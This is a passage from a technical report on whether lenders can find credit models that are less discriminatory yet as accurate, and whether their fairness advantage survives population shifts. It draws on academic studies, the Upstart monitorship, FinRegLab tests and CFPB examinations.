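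Liu and colleagues prove that checking this one way of filling in the data is enough. If the current model is not on the frontier even under these favourable assumptions, a single alternative is more accurate in both groups, with no increase in disparity, for every possible set of missing outcomes. Econometricians call this approach partial identification. The aim is to find conclusions that hold for all possible values of the missing data, without estimating the true ones.

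This makes it hard for a challenger to pass. Suppose it disagrees with the current model about 40 applicants with missing outcomes, 20 from each group. The analyst has to count all 40 as the challenger's errors, so to have the lower error count in each group, the challenger must make more than 20 fewer errors than the current model among that group's borrowers. Many genuine LDAs would fail, and a challenger that passes may still leave the disparity unchanged, since the proof guarantees only that it does not rise.

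The approach also requires some known repayers and some known defaulters among every kind of applicant. A lender that follows a strict cutoff has no such records for applicants below it. The result so far assumes that the distribution of records is fully known. In their October 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues list the corresponding test for finite samples as work in progress.

Liu and colleagues provide a finite-sample test under a stronger assumption, that outcomes are "missing at random". Under this assumption, applicants who were refused loans would have repaid at the same rate as borrowers with the same recorded features. The analyst can then use borrowers to represent similar people without loans. If applicants of some type had a 25 percent chance of approval, each borrower of that type counts as four applicants. Liu and colleagues prove that the test has the correct error rate in large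 samples, but they have yet to apply it to real data. The assumption fails if loan officers used information that is not in the records, such as their impression of an applicant in an interview. Refused applicants may then be riskier than borrowers with the same recorded features.

### Estimating what a large model could achieve

A plaintiff who challenges a large model may lack the computing power and data to train a rival. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose using small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. Their frontier is the lowest prediction loss possible at each level of disparity $\Delta$. In simplified form, their formula for it is

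$$\text{loss}(\Delta)\approx C_1+\frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}}+\frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}}+s(\Delta;\,C_5,C_6,C_7),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of training records, and $s$ is a curve whose shape depends on the last three constants. A larger model or dataset lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so a plaintiff can learn the shape from small models and then calculate how far the curve moves.

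The plaintiff trains small models with penalties of different strengths on the disparity, keeps those with the lowest loss at each disparity, and fits the seven constants to them. The plaintiff then enters the sizes of the contested model and its training data to estimate the frontier for models of that size. If the contested model has a disparity of 12 points and the estimated frontier reaches the same loss at 7, a model of equal size could have had a disparity about 5 points smaller at the same loss. The defendant would have to disclose the two sizes and supply a small sample of training data, but not the model itself.

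The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that a plaintiff could fit it with as few as seven small models. Seven is a bare minimum, because a curve with seven adjustable constants may pass almost exactly through seven points even if the formula is wrong. They recommend training more, and their own experiments used three training runs at each of 100 penalty strengths.

Those experiments used only synthetic data, with 10,000 people and 20 features. The fitted curves followed the results closely but not perfectly as the size of the model changed. Cen and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, so they did not test the part of the formula that depends on it. They also found that many sets of constants fitted the same results. This is a serious problem for extrapolation, since curves that agree for small models may diverge for large ones. The method does not yet provide confidence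 intervals.

They argue that the method is conservative because the small models a plaintiff finds cannot be better than the true frontier, and the theoretical formula is an upper bound on the loss. But errors in the fitted constants can move the estimate in either direction, so the plaintiff may claim a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) that no one could train.

The theory also assumes that group membership changes the log-odds of the outcome by the same amount for everyone, which is true of the synthetic data but may not be true of real lending data. The formula measures disparity in average scores, which can differ from the disparity in approvals once a lender applies a cutoff. It also covers models that use group membership as an input, which a lender may not be allowed to do. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court might insist on seeing an actual alternative, but suggest that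 their estimate could then at least support a request for access to the defendant's model and data.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Data needed | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule (Hays and colleagues) | Is another retrained model likely to be worth its cost? | Measured disparities of the models trained so far | The true gap falls by no more than the measured gap as the search continues |
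| Improvability test (Auerbach and colleagues) | Can someone improve the current model by a stated amount? | Features, groups and outcomes for a random sample | The analyst knows everyone's outcome |
| Frontier with any missing outcomes (Liu and colleagues) | Does an alternative win whatever the missing outcomes are? | Features and groups for all applicants, outcomes for some | Every kind of applicant includes known repayers and known defaulters |
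| Frontier with outcomes missing at random (Liu and colleagues) | Does an LDA exist, by their broad definition? | The same | The recorded features account for any link between approval and repayment |
| Scaling formula (Cen and colleagues) | How far is a large model from the best possible? | Small training and test samples, and the sizes of the contested model and its dataset | A formula fitted to small models also holds for large ones |

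Two of these methods can support opposite sides in the same case without either being wrong. A lender might hold a valid certificate that retraining its logistic regression on mortgage data is no longer worthwhile. A plaintiff could then search among boosted trees and reject the hypothesis that the lender's model cannot be improved. The lender would have searched long enough, but only among logistic regressions. It could have avoided this by including boosted trees in its random training procedure from the start.

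## Tests on shifted populations

The certificates and tests in the previous section apply to the population that supplied the data. The lender's next applicants may come from a different population, for example because the lender has opened branches in another state or because unemployment has risen. Using a model can also change the applicant pool, since people may alter their finances to suit it or stop applying after a refusal. Even a search with unlimited data and no selection effect can therefore pick a model whose gap in deployment is larger than the baseline's.

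### Four ways a population can change

Only some changes in a population affect approval gaps, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of change. The definitions of covariate shift and label shift here follow *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022).

- In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people in the same group with the same features repay at the same rate as before. An advertising campaign that attracts more renters could cause this.
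- In label shift, the share of each group that would repay changes, but repayers still resemble earlier repayers and defaulters still resemble earlier defaulters.
- In demographic shift, the share of people in some category changes, such as the share over 60, while people within each category stay the same. The term comes from Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*.
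- In concept drift, the relation between features and outcomes changes. If restaurants close across a city, their staff may start to default more often than their credit histories suggest.

Concept drift alone does not change an approval gap, because the model still makes the same decisions about the same kinds of people. It can reduce accuracy, however, so an alternative model might stop serving the lender as well as the baseline does. The gap also stays the same if only the relative sizes of the two groups change, because each approval rate is calculated within a group. The gap can change when the make-up of a group changes, for instance when a larger share of the women who apply are over 60.

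Label shift changes approval gaps, but often by similar amounts for equally accurate models. In the earlier table of 200 applicants, half of group B would repay. Model 1 approves 70 percent of B's repayers and 10 percent of its defaulters, and Model 2 approves 80 and 20 percent. If B's repayment rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, the share of B approved falls from 40 to 34 percent under Model 1 and from 50 to 44 percent under Model 2. The approval gap between the groups grows by 6 points under both models, so Model 2's gap remains 20 points smaller.

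### How the better model becomes the worse one

Covariate shift can do more harm. Suppose models A and B both approve 60 percent of group 1. In group 2, A approves 40 percent of renters and 40 percent of homeowners, while B approves 60 percent of renters and 30 percent of homeowners.

| Share of renters in group 2 | A's gap (points) | B's gap (points) | B's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 20 | 10 | 10 |
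| One third | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| One quarter | 20 | 22.5 | −2.5 |

If two thirds of group 2 in the lender's records are renters, the lender will choose B. But if only a quarter of next year's applicants in that group are renters, A would have produced a smaller gap.

The ranking can reverse because B approves more renters than A but fewer homeowners, so its advantage depends on renters continuing to apply. If B approved at least as many of both, no change in the share of renters could make its gap larger than A's. A lender can therefore assess some of this risk before deployment by checking which applicants get different decisions from the two models.

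### Moving models between places and years

In the second experiment of *D-Hacking*, Black and colleagues trained and tested four types of model on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the Boston area. They did the same with models that predict income, using California for training and testing and Tennessee as the new population. The table gives the gaps in selection rates in percentage points.

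| Model type | Mortgages, Suffolk County | Mortgages, more rural area | Income, California | Income, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81 | 12.07 | 7.83 | 10.22 |
| Logistic regression | 8.69 | 30.63 | 3.52 | 9.66 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 5.94 | 8.81 | 12.74 |
| Support vector machine | 1.12 | 2.68 | 3.26 | 11.48 |

Disparity rose for all four models on both datasets after the population shift, and the model that had the smallest disparity before the shift no longer did afterward. On the income data, the support vector machine went from the smallest disparity to the third smallest. On the mortgage data, accuracy rose for all four models, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the increase in disparity.

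The eight increases come from only two population shifts, so they are not eight independent results. If the groups' features differ more in Tennessee than in California, nearly any model will have a larger gap there. The changes in which model ranks first are also weak evidence, because the original top models led by only 0.10 and 0.26 points. All four accuracies for Suffolk County are multiples of 1/127, which suggests a test set of 127 applicants. If a model approved 90 percent of each of two equally sized groups in a sample of that size, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 5 points. Sampling error of that size could easily explain the support vector machine's increase on the mortgage data, but probably not the 22-point increase for logistic regression.

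Black and colleagues trained these models with Fairlearn to limit the gap in the original population and did not pick them from many random seeds, so they differ from the lender's 100 versions. The results show that a small gap may not last after a move to a new population. They don't show whether the models kept their advantage over an ordinary model, because Black and colleagues did not measure an ordinary baseline after the move. In the more rural area, an ordinary logistic regression's gap could have been well above or well below the constrained model's 30.63 points.

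In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested models across all 50 US states. They created the Folktables collection and used it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained boosted trees on one state's data, tested them on the other 49 and measured the gap between racial groups. Both accuracy and the gap could rise or fall in a new state. Adjusting the cutoffs to remove the gap in one state did not reliably remove it in others.

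Results changed less over time than between places. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap stayed almost constant, both for an ordinary model and for models with three kinds of fairness intervention. A model adjusted to have no gap in 2014 still had almost none four years later, while the ordinary model's gap remained. This test is better evidence of whether a fairer model keeps its advantage than the test from California to Tennessee, because it includes an ordinary model on the same later data.

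A lender should not expect the same stability, partly because the years from 2014 to 2018 did not include a recession. A census survey also covers the whole population, which changes slowly, whereas advertising and competitors' prices can quickly change who applies to a particular lender. Stable national figures may also hide changes within states that cancel out. Chen and colleagues applied state models from 2014 to data from 2018 and found that the gap could grow while accuracy fell.

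### Choosing the fairest model at one hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closer to the lender's problem, because they choose the fairest of many models in one place and test it in others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to look for three conditions or predict that an X-ray showed no disease. They used six training methods, with 12 settings and three random seeds for each, so most of the variation among the models came from deliberate choices.

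The researchers measured gaps between groups in how often the models missed a condition or wrongly declared a patient healthy, since either error could delay treatment. The groups were defined by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For each of 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their fairness gaps elsewhere. A correlation near 1 means the models rank in nearly the same order in both places.

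The correlation between models' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs and −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. With a correlation of −0.50, if the relation is roughly linear, a model two standard deviations fairer than average in Boston would tend to be one standard deviation less fair than average elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were positive but below 0.5. Only one of the outside collections records race, so the results involving race depend on a single comparison between hospitals.

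Yang and colleagues also simulated a developer who sees only the Boston data, discards models that perform poorly, and picks the remaining model with the smallest gap. They compared that model's gap in each new setting with the gap of the best model there, which a developer could identify only by testing in that setting. On average over 42 settings, choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston worked less well than choosing the model whose internal representation of the X-ray revealed least about the patient's demographic group.

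The paper gives a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ for this difference. A rank test on 42 settings could not produce a value that small, so the test probably treated 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations. The average difference may still be real, but the p-value greatly overstates the evidence for it.

This comparison shows that the fairest model in Boston was often not the fairest elsewhere, but it does not show how often that model was worse than an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues came closer to answering that when they compared the fairest model from each training method. A method designed to remove demographic information had a smaller average gap at other hospitals than ordinary training did, so some of the advantage of changing the training method carried over. The study used only three seeds for each setting, so it provides little evidence about any advantage that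 comes from seeds alone.

They also show how to find the source of a change in the gap by calculating each group's error rate before and after the move. One model trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it wrongly declared sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A lender could do the same with approval rates to see which group's approvals have changed.

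### Models that stay accurate may not stay fair

The Yang results suggest that accuracy survives a shift better than fairness does. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that a model in the Rashomon set stays in a slightly larger Rashomon set after a small covariate shift. This result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that a lender's model would stay as fair after the shift.

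The theorem measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the divergence between the old and new populations is at most $\epsilon^2/8$, every model within $\epsilon/2$ of the best on the old population is within $\epsilon$ of the best on the new one.

If $\epsilon$ is 2 points, a shift of this size can change any model's error rate by at most half a point. In the worst case, a model that was 1 point behind the best gets half a point worse, while the model that is best on the new population improves by half a point, so the difference between them is at most 2 points. The theorem limits only the differences between models, so all of them may become less accurate if the new population is harder to predict.

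The theorem allows only a very small shift. If renters made up two thirds of applicants and nothing else changed, it would cover a fall in their share from 66.7 to about 66.2 percent. A new advertising campaign could easily change the share by more than that.

A second theorem covers changes to the records themselves. If $K$ of $n$ records change, every model in the old Rashomon set belongs to the new one once the tolerance increases by $2K/n$. Hsu and colleagues tested this on four datasets. The Rashomon sets were nearly identical after changes to 2 percent of the records, and more than 80 percent of the models remained after changes to 6 percent. But for a 6 percent change, the theorem requires increasing the tolerance by 12 percentage points, while the usual tolerance is 1 to 3 points.

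Neither theorem involves groups, and a model can lose its fairness advantage while staying accurate. Suppose models A and B from the renter example each correctly classify 80 percent of renters and 80 percent of homeowners in both groups. Both models are 80 percent accurate whatever the share of renters, so both remain in the Rashomon set. But B's fairness advantage drops from 10 points to minus 2.5 as the share of renters in group 2 falls from two thirds to one quarter.

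This problem is worse for small groups, because accuracy is averaged over all applicants. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of applicants. A shift that satisfies the theorem's condition, and so changes overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, can change that group's approval rate by about 2 percentage points.

The theorems are still useful in practice because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, a developer can respond to a small shift by looking for a good model in the existing set instead of starting again. The lender could keep all 100 versions and compare their gaps again on recent applicants. It would then need fresh data to test the version it chose.

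### Testing an advantage against a possible shift

A lender can use existing records to test a version of its model on later applicants. For example, it could choose the version using applications from 2024 and compare it with the baseline on applications from 2025. Measuring approval gaps does not require repayment data, so this test can include applicants the lender refused. A lender that operates in several states could also choose a version using data from some states and test it on data from the others.

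Such a test measures performance only under the change that happened. A million applications from 2025 would give a precise answer for that year, but not for a recession in 2027. For estimating how much the advantage varies, testing on several years and regions is more useful than adding records from one year.

Reweighting lets the lender test the effect of a change before it happens. To simulate a drop in renters from two thirds to one quarter of group 2, the lender gives each renter in the group a weight of 0.375 (one quarter divided by two thirds) and each homeowner a weight of 2.25 (three quarters divided by one third). B's weighted approval rate in group 2 is then 37.5 percent, and the lender can see the reversal without new applications.

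Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on fewer people. With these weights, 1,000 applicants provide roughly as much information as 561 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that new renters resemble old renters in every way that affects the models' decisions. If a campaign attracts much younger renters, the lender has to reweight by age as well.

Giguere and colleagues built this idea into a training method called Shifty, which they present as the first to guarantee fairness under demographic shift without data from deployment. It works as follows:

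1. The user gives the future share of each demographic category, or a range for each share.
2. The method trains a candidate model that appears accurate and fair.
3. It reweights the data to calculate an upper confidence limit on the model's unfairness in the new population. If the user has given ranges, it looks for the population within them that has the highest limit.
4. It returns the model only if that limit is within the user's tolerance. Otherwise, it reports that it has found no solution.

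Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult data and on the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. Models from earlier methods sometimes exceeded the fairness limit after a shift, while Shifty's did not. With enough training data, Shifty's models were also as accurate as the others. But the researchers made the new populations by resampling the old records in a way that satisfied Shifty's assumptions. The results therefore confirm that Shifty can handle the kind of shift it was designed for. The researchers warn that the guarantee may fail under any other kind.

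Shifty limits one model's unfairness, but the lender wants to know whether the new model is fairer than the old one. The lender can apply the same test to the difference between the two models' gaps. In the renter example, if the lender expects renters to make up between 20 and 60 percent of group 2, B's advantage could be anywhere from −4 to 8 points, so choosing B is not safe. If the lender is confident that the share will stay above one third, choosing B is safe, apart from sampling error.

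Chen and colleagues take a more general approach, which limits how large a gap could become under any shift up to a given size. One version of their bound is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}\le\Delta_{\text{old}}+\sum_g L_g B_g,$$

where $B_g$ is the largest shift expected in group $g$, and $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which a shift in that group can increase the gap. They compared their bounds with census data and found them usable even when the assumptions held only approximately.

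Separate bounds for the old and new models can make an advantage look less secure than it is. If label shift could change each group's repayment rate by up to 10 points, Model 1's gap in the earlier table could fall from 30 points to 18.6, and Model 2's could rise from 10 points to 21.8. These ranges overlap, even though Model 2 would keep an advantage of at least 19.6 points. Both models would face the same applicants, so their gaps would move almost together, and the difference between them could change by only about 0.4 points. The lender should therefore bound the difference directly.

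A bound is much less useful if the lender cannot say what kind of shift to expect. In the renter example, B's 10-point advantage survives any fall in the share of renters from two thirds down to one third. If any shift is possible, replacing only 5 percent of group 2's applicants could eliminate the advantage. In this worst case, only B would approve the applicants who leave, and only A would approve those who arrive. Each replacement narrows the gap by two approvals, because B loses one and A gains one. Such a change is very unlikely, but a guarantee against every possible shift has to allow for it.

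A lender that chooses which shifts to test may choose those on which its model performs well. Black and colleagues recommend "discrimination stress testing", in which a regulator applies the model to a hypothetical population the firm has not seen. Firms could eventually learn to do well on a fixed test population, even a secret one, so the regulator would have to replace it regularly or use several.

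None of the studies in this section picks a model from random retrainings and then tracks both that model and its baseline in deployment. They show that an advantage can disappear or reverse, but how often this happens to a lender that searches by changing seeds has not been measured. The closest result on a later population is the RisCanvi test described earlier, but that study pooled many scoring systems instead of choosing one.

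A lender could easily measure the advantage retained in deployment by running the old model on every new application, without acting on the result, and comparing the two models' approval gaps each month. This comparison would not capture any effect of the new model on who applies. To measure that effect, the lender would have to use the two models in separate but similar markets.

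## Evidence from lenders and regulators

Large US lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades and hold the records needed to compare an old model with its replacement, but they publish almost none of this work. The public evidence comes from interviews with people who do the testing, one lender that let outsiders examine its model, researchers who built credit models from credit bureau records, and summaries of federal examinations.

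### How lenders look for alternatives

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Most said drop-one analysis was the main way to reduce a disparity. In this method, the firm removes one feature, retrains the model, checks the disparity and accuracy, and then does the same for the next feature. A model with 40 features yields only 40 alternatives this way, and removing a feature may change little if others contain similar information.

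A few participants described much larger searches. Their firms train thousands of models with different features and settings, and pick the fairest of those that lose no more than 1 or 2 percent of performance. One engineer's firm sets a budget in advance and stops searching when it is spent. Unlike the stopping rule of Hays and colleagues, a budget does not help the firm estimate what further searching would achieve.

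The engineer's legal department approved this method because the firm uses demographic data only to compare finished models. Many firms avoid penalising disparity during training because they fear that using race at that stage would count as intentional discrimination. Another engineer's firm used one such method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities during training and feeds this information back to the first. That engineer called it "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis.

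None of the firms Black and colleagues describe changes only the random seed. The firms' larger searches are still exposed to the selection effect, and the study does not report whether firms then test the chosen model on untouched data. One institution limits how often developers can check a model's disparity so that they cannot infer demographic information from repeated checks. The limit should also reduce overfitting to the evaluation data.

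Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The gap between the estimated groups can differ from the gap between the actual groups, and collecting more applications does not remove this error. Most of the experiments in earlier sections avoid this problem.

### How much performance lenders will give up

Some firms accept a loss in performance of 1 or 2 percent, while others accept none. One specialist described developers whose baseline scored 0.50 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic and who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49. The statistic measures how well a model separates defaulters from repayers. Firms also measure performance differently, and some convert any loss directly into dollars.

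The fair lending team usually only advises, while business managers decide how much loss is acceptable and whether to adopt an alternative. An executive may keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Some participants said their firms mainly wanted a documented search to show regulators. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often did not test conventional models.

Two specialists told Black and colleagues that firms are inconsistent because they may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet reject a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity. This is a fair objection to the claim that a tiny loss is intolerable. But firms may tolerate gradual decline because rebuilding a model is expensive, and an alternative model that starts 2.5 percent worse can decline too.

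The sample may overstate how much work lenders do. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and referrals, approached more than 100, and interviewed nobody from a smaller institution. Their interview guide includes a question for engineers about how often they have seen an alternative replace a baseline, but the paper gives no count. The paper also does not report whether firms compare the two models' disparities again after deployment, and the guide has no question about this.

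### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

Upstart runs a lending platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans for partner banks and investors. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage communities of colour. The groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

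The monitor measured disparity with the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. In the first table of this report, the AIR is 0.57 under Model 1 and 0.83 under Model 2. The monitor looked for alternatives if any group's AIR was below 0.90. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022.

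These figures come from a model in use, and they show that a disparity can change direction within a year. Hispanic applicants had a favourable AIR in early 2021 and an unfavourable one in early 2022, though it was still at least 0.90. Changes in the model, the applicants or the calculation method could explain the reversal.

The monitor looked for alternatives by searching for combinations of Upstart's existing features that reduced the disparity, adjusting the training settings and retraining the model. It used the disparity to guide this search but does not describe adding it as a penalty in training. The report focuses on two of the resulting models, Model 2 and Model 4, which are unrelated to the models in the earlier table. "Error" in the table below is Upstart's confidential measure of how badly a model predicts default and early repayment.

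| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher, by an unpublished amount | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would gain from both alternatives because it earns a fee on each loan, while its partners would lose profit. The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic because they assume Upstart's existing model is exactly right, so any disagreement with it counts as a mistake. When the monitor checked borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred.

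The monitor calculated the AIRs on 100,000 applicants from early 2021. With that many people, chance is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, but a later change in the population could still remove it. The monitor also had data on applicants from the third quarter of 2021 and could have compared the models' approval rates on them, but the report includes no such comparison.

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem for the claim that the models perform about equally well. The error figures cover only people who received loans, but Model 2 would also approve some people Upstart had refused. Using Model 2 would have shown whether those people repaid, but Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished.

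### The dispute over 4.8 points

The monitor recommended treating an alternative like Model 2 as good enough, and Upstart refused. They disagreed about whether a few more points of error are a real loss.

Upstart measures error by cross-validation, using five tests on different parts of the loan data. The average error of its model had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that by adopting a model, Upstart accepts that the model's error may be 10 points higher than measured. A court might therefore find that any alternative within those 10 points serves Upstart's needs equally well. Model 2 met this standard and Model 4 did not.

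Upstart instead compares two models on the same test loans to see whether one is consistently better. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that the monitor's standard was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart said it could tolerate less loss of accuracy than a traditional bank because it depends on outside investors who care greatly about accuracy.

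Upstart has the better method for deciding whether a difference is real. Testing both models on the same people cancels the error they share, as it does with disparities. If Model 2's error were 4.8 points higher in every test, it would clearly be the less accurate model, however much the results varied between tests. The monitor's tolerance also depends on the number of tests. The monitor estimated that 15 tests would narrow the range from 10 points to about 5. By the same reasoning, 60 tests would narrow it to about 3, and Model 2 would fail even though neither model had changed.

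The monitor had some evidence that a real difference may still be too small to matter. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, its error was 0.4 points higher, and it did better in two of five subsets. In a separate test, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's model did at every level of risk, so its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment.

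The test on later loans covers only one quarter, and the monitor chose the alternative's features using data that included those loans. The test also compared accuracy but not disparity, so it shows that an accuracy loss can shrink over time but not whether a fairness advantage lasts. Upstart could also point out that it usually updates its model only if the new version reduces the error by at least 1 point, which suggests that it considers a difference of 4.8 points worth having.

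The two sides never agreed, but Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed its own form of adversarial debiasing, which it said could reduce disparities substantially. Relman Colfax did not verify this. Upstart cited the method's operating costs and planned to use it mainly when an adverse impact ratio (AIR) fell below 0.80.

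### FinRegLab's test of commercial tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools that companies sell to lenders. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the team built credit models from a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. Seven companies took part.

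In a 2022 workshop paper with the same title, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) compared ways of making the models less discriminatory. Four companies proposed alternatives, and the researchers added a method of their own. The methods fall into three broad types:

- Some removed the features most closely linked to the disparity, or gave some records more weight in retraining.
- Some penalised disparity during training. Changing the size of the penalty produced a range of models with different balances of accuracy and fairness.
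- One retrained the model with many combinations of features and settings, without using demographic data. A compliance team could then compare the results and choose.

Removing features made the models much less accurate and hardly reduced the disparity. The penalties and the automated retraining search worked better. None of these automated methods was best in every case, because results depended on the model and the measure of disparity. A lender unwilling to use race in training may therefore still find good alternatives by retraining, provided it varies features and settings.

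A chart in FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) has an AIR axis from 0.72 to 0.80 and an AUC axis from 0.855 to 0.870. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. If a lender approved half of its non-minority applicants, moving from the bottom to the top of that AIR range would raise the minority approval rate from 36 to 40 percent. This would be a useful reduction in the approval gap, from 14 percentage points to 10.

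The researchers also used what they call deployment data, which had a different mix of applicants, and concluded that the automated tools "generalize well to new data sets". Of these sources, this study comes closest to testing whether a model's advantage lasts, but no lender had used the models to make decisions. The workshop paper also says that the companies generated improvements using the deployment data, so the result may show that a tool can find a good alternative for a new population, not that an alternative chosen for the old population keeps its advantage.

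Credit bureau records reduce the number of missing outcomes, because someone whom one lender refuses may borrow from another. They still contain no repayment history for people who could not borrow anywhere. The companies did not have the names of some features, so they may have done worse than they would for a real client. But companies that volunteer for such a test may have better tools than the average lender.

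### What federal examiners reported

Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could inspect lenders' models directly. According to a CFPB fair lending report in the Federal Register (2024), the agency's work on credit cards included checking whether lenders had searched for less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders that used complex scoring models. The CFPB directed lenders to consider, among other things, "alternative models generated through automated testing".

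According to Orrick (2025), CFPB examiners found disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants compared with White applicants, and suggested that how lenders developed or used their models may have contributed. WBK's *CFPB Issues Supervisory Highlights on Advanced Technologies* adds that there were disparities in prices as well as approvals. In a podcast from the law firm Troutman, a speaker recalled that the CFPB had also said it would itself search for alternatives to lenders' models.

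These disparities came from models in use, but the alternatives lenders were told to consider were not yet in use. A lender could generate them by retraining or by penalising disparity, since the term "automated testing" covers both. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether a particular lender adopted an alternative or what happened next. More such findings are unlikely soon because, according to Black and colleagues, the CFPB has essentially stopped reviewing lenders for disparate impact.

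| Evidence | How the alternatives were made | When disparity was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Mostly by retraining without one feature, sometimes by a larger search or a penalty | Before deployment |
| Upstart monitorship | By retraining with other features and settings | Before deployment for the alternatives, during use for Upstart's model |
| FinRegLab's study | By retraining or by penalising disparity | On historical data only |
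| CFPB examinations | By "automated testing" | During use for the lenders' own models |

None of these sources reports the disparity of an alternative after a lender had adopted it.

### Industry doubts about cheap improvements

Black, Koepke and colleagues argued that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, but people who build credit models often doubt that they can reduce discrimination without losing accuracy. Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, partly agrees with the model builders. It writes that less discriminatory models "often perform worse" on the lender's chosen measure, because the lender has already optimised its baseline for that measure.

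In Consumer Reports' *Consumer groups call on CFPB to protect consumers from discriminatory algorithms*, consumer groups reply that machine learning has made searching much easier, so firms can now find comparable, fairer models more quickly. FinRegLab's results support them against anyone who judges such searches by drop-one analysis, which performed badly in its tests. But a faster search doesn't settle whether the remaining loss of accuracy is acceptable, and FinRegLab found that the change in accuracy varied even among the better methods.

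Some in the industry also say the disparity comes mostly from outside the model. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that Upstart called approval gaps for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". One engineer in the interview study said a lender could justify lower average credit scores for Black applicants by pointing to higher observed default rates. Different repayment rates limit how far a search can reduce the gap, but a particular lender may still be able to shrink its gap without losing accuracy.

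Lenders must consider many groups at once, while most experiments in this report compare two. An alternative that helps Black applicants may harm women or older people. The monitor would have rejected any alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group, and Model 2 passed that test. Each such condition leaves fewer models to choose from, so a lender should expect a smaller improvement than a two-group experiment suggests.

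Lenders that accept no measured loss of accuracy may also be overestimating their current model. If a firm chose that model because it was the most accurate of many candidates on a dataset, its accuracy on that data probably overstates how well it predicts for new borrowers. An alternative can then look slightly worse on the same data but perform just as well on new borrowers. Testing both models on new loans would show how much of the current model's lead is real.

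## Which data should decide whether an alternative counts

A firm can use data from new loans to settle which of two models is better. That data is harder to use in a lawsuit, because the firm had to choose its model before those loans existed. A court that compares the firm's model with a plaintiff's alternative has to decide which data to use, and that decision can determine who wins.

### Why a better result on existing records is not enough

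Laufer and colleagues argue that measurements on existing records cannot by themselves establish that a model is an LDA. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model's accuracy and disparity depend on the dataset, so any comparison of two models needs one.
2. After deployment, anyone who has the decisions and the applicants' groups can calculate the disparity. Accuracy is much harder to measure, because repayment takes years to observe and the labels are selective.
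3. A plaintiff can search for an alternative using both the firm's development records and the records of later applicants. The firm had only the development records when it chose.
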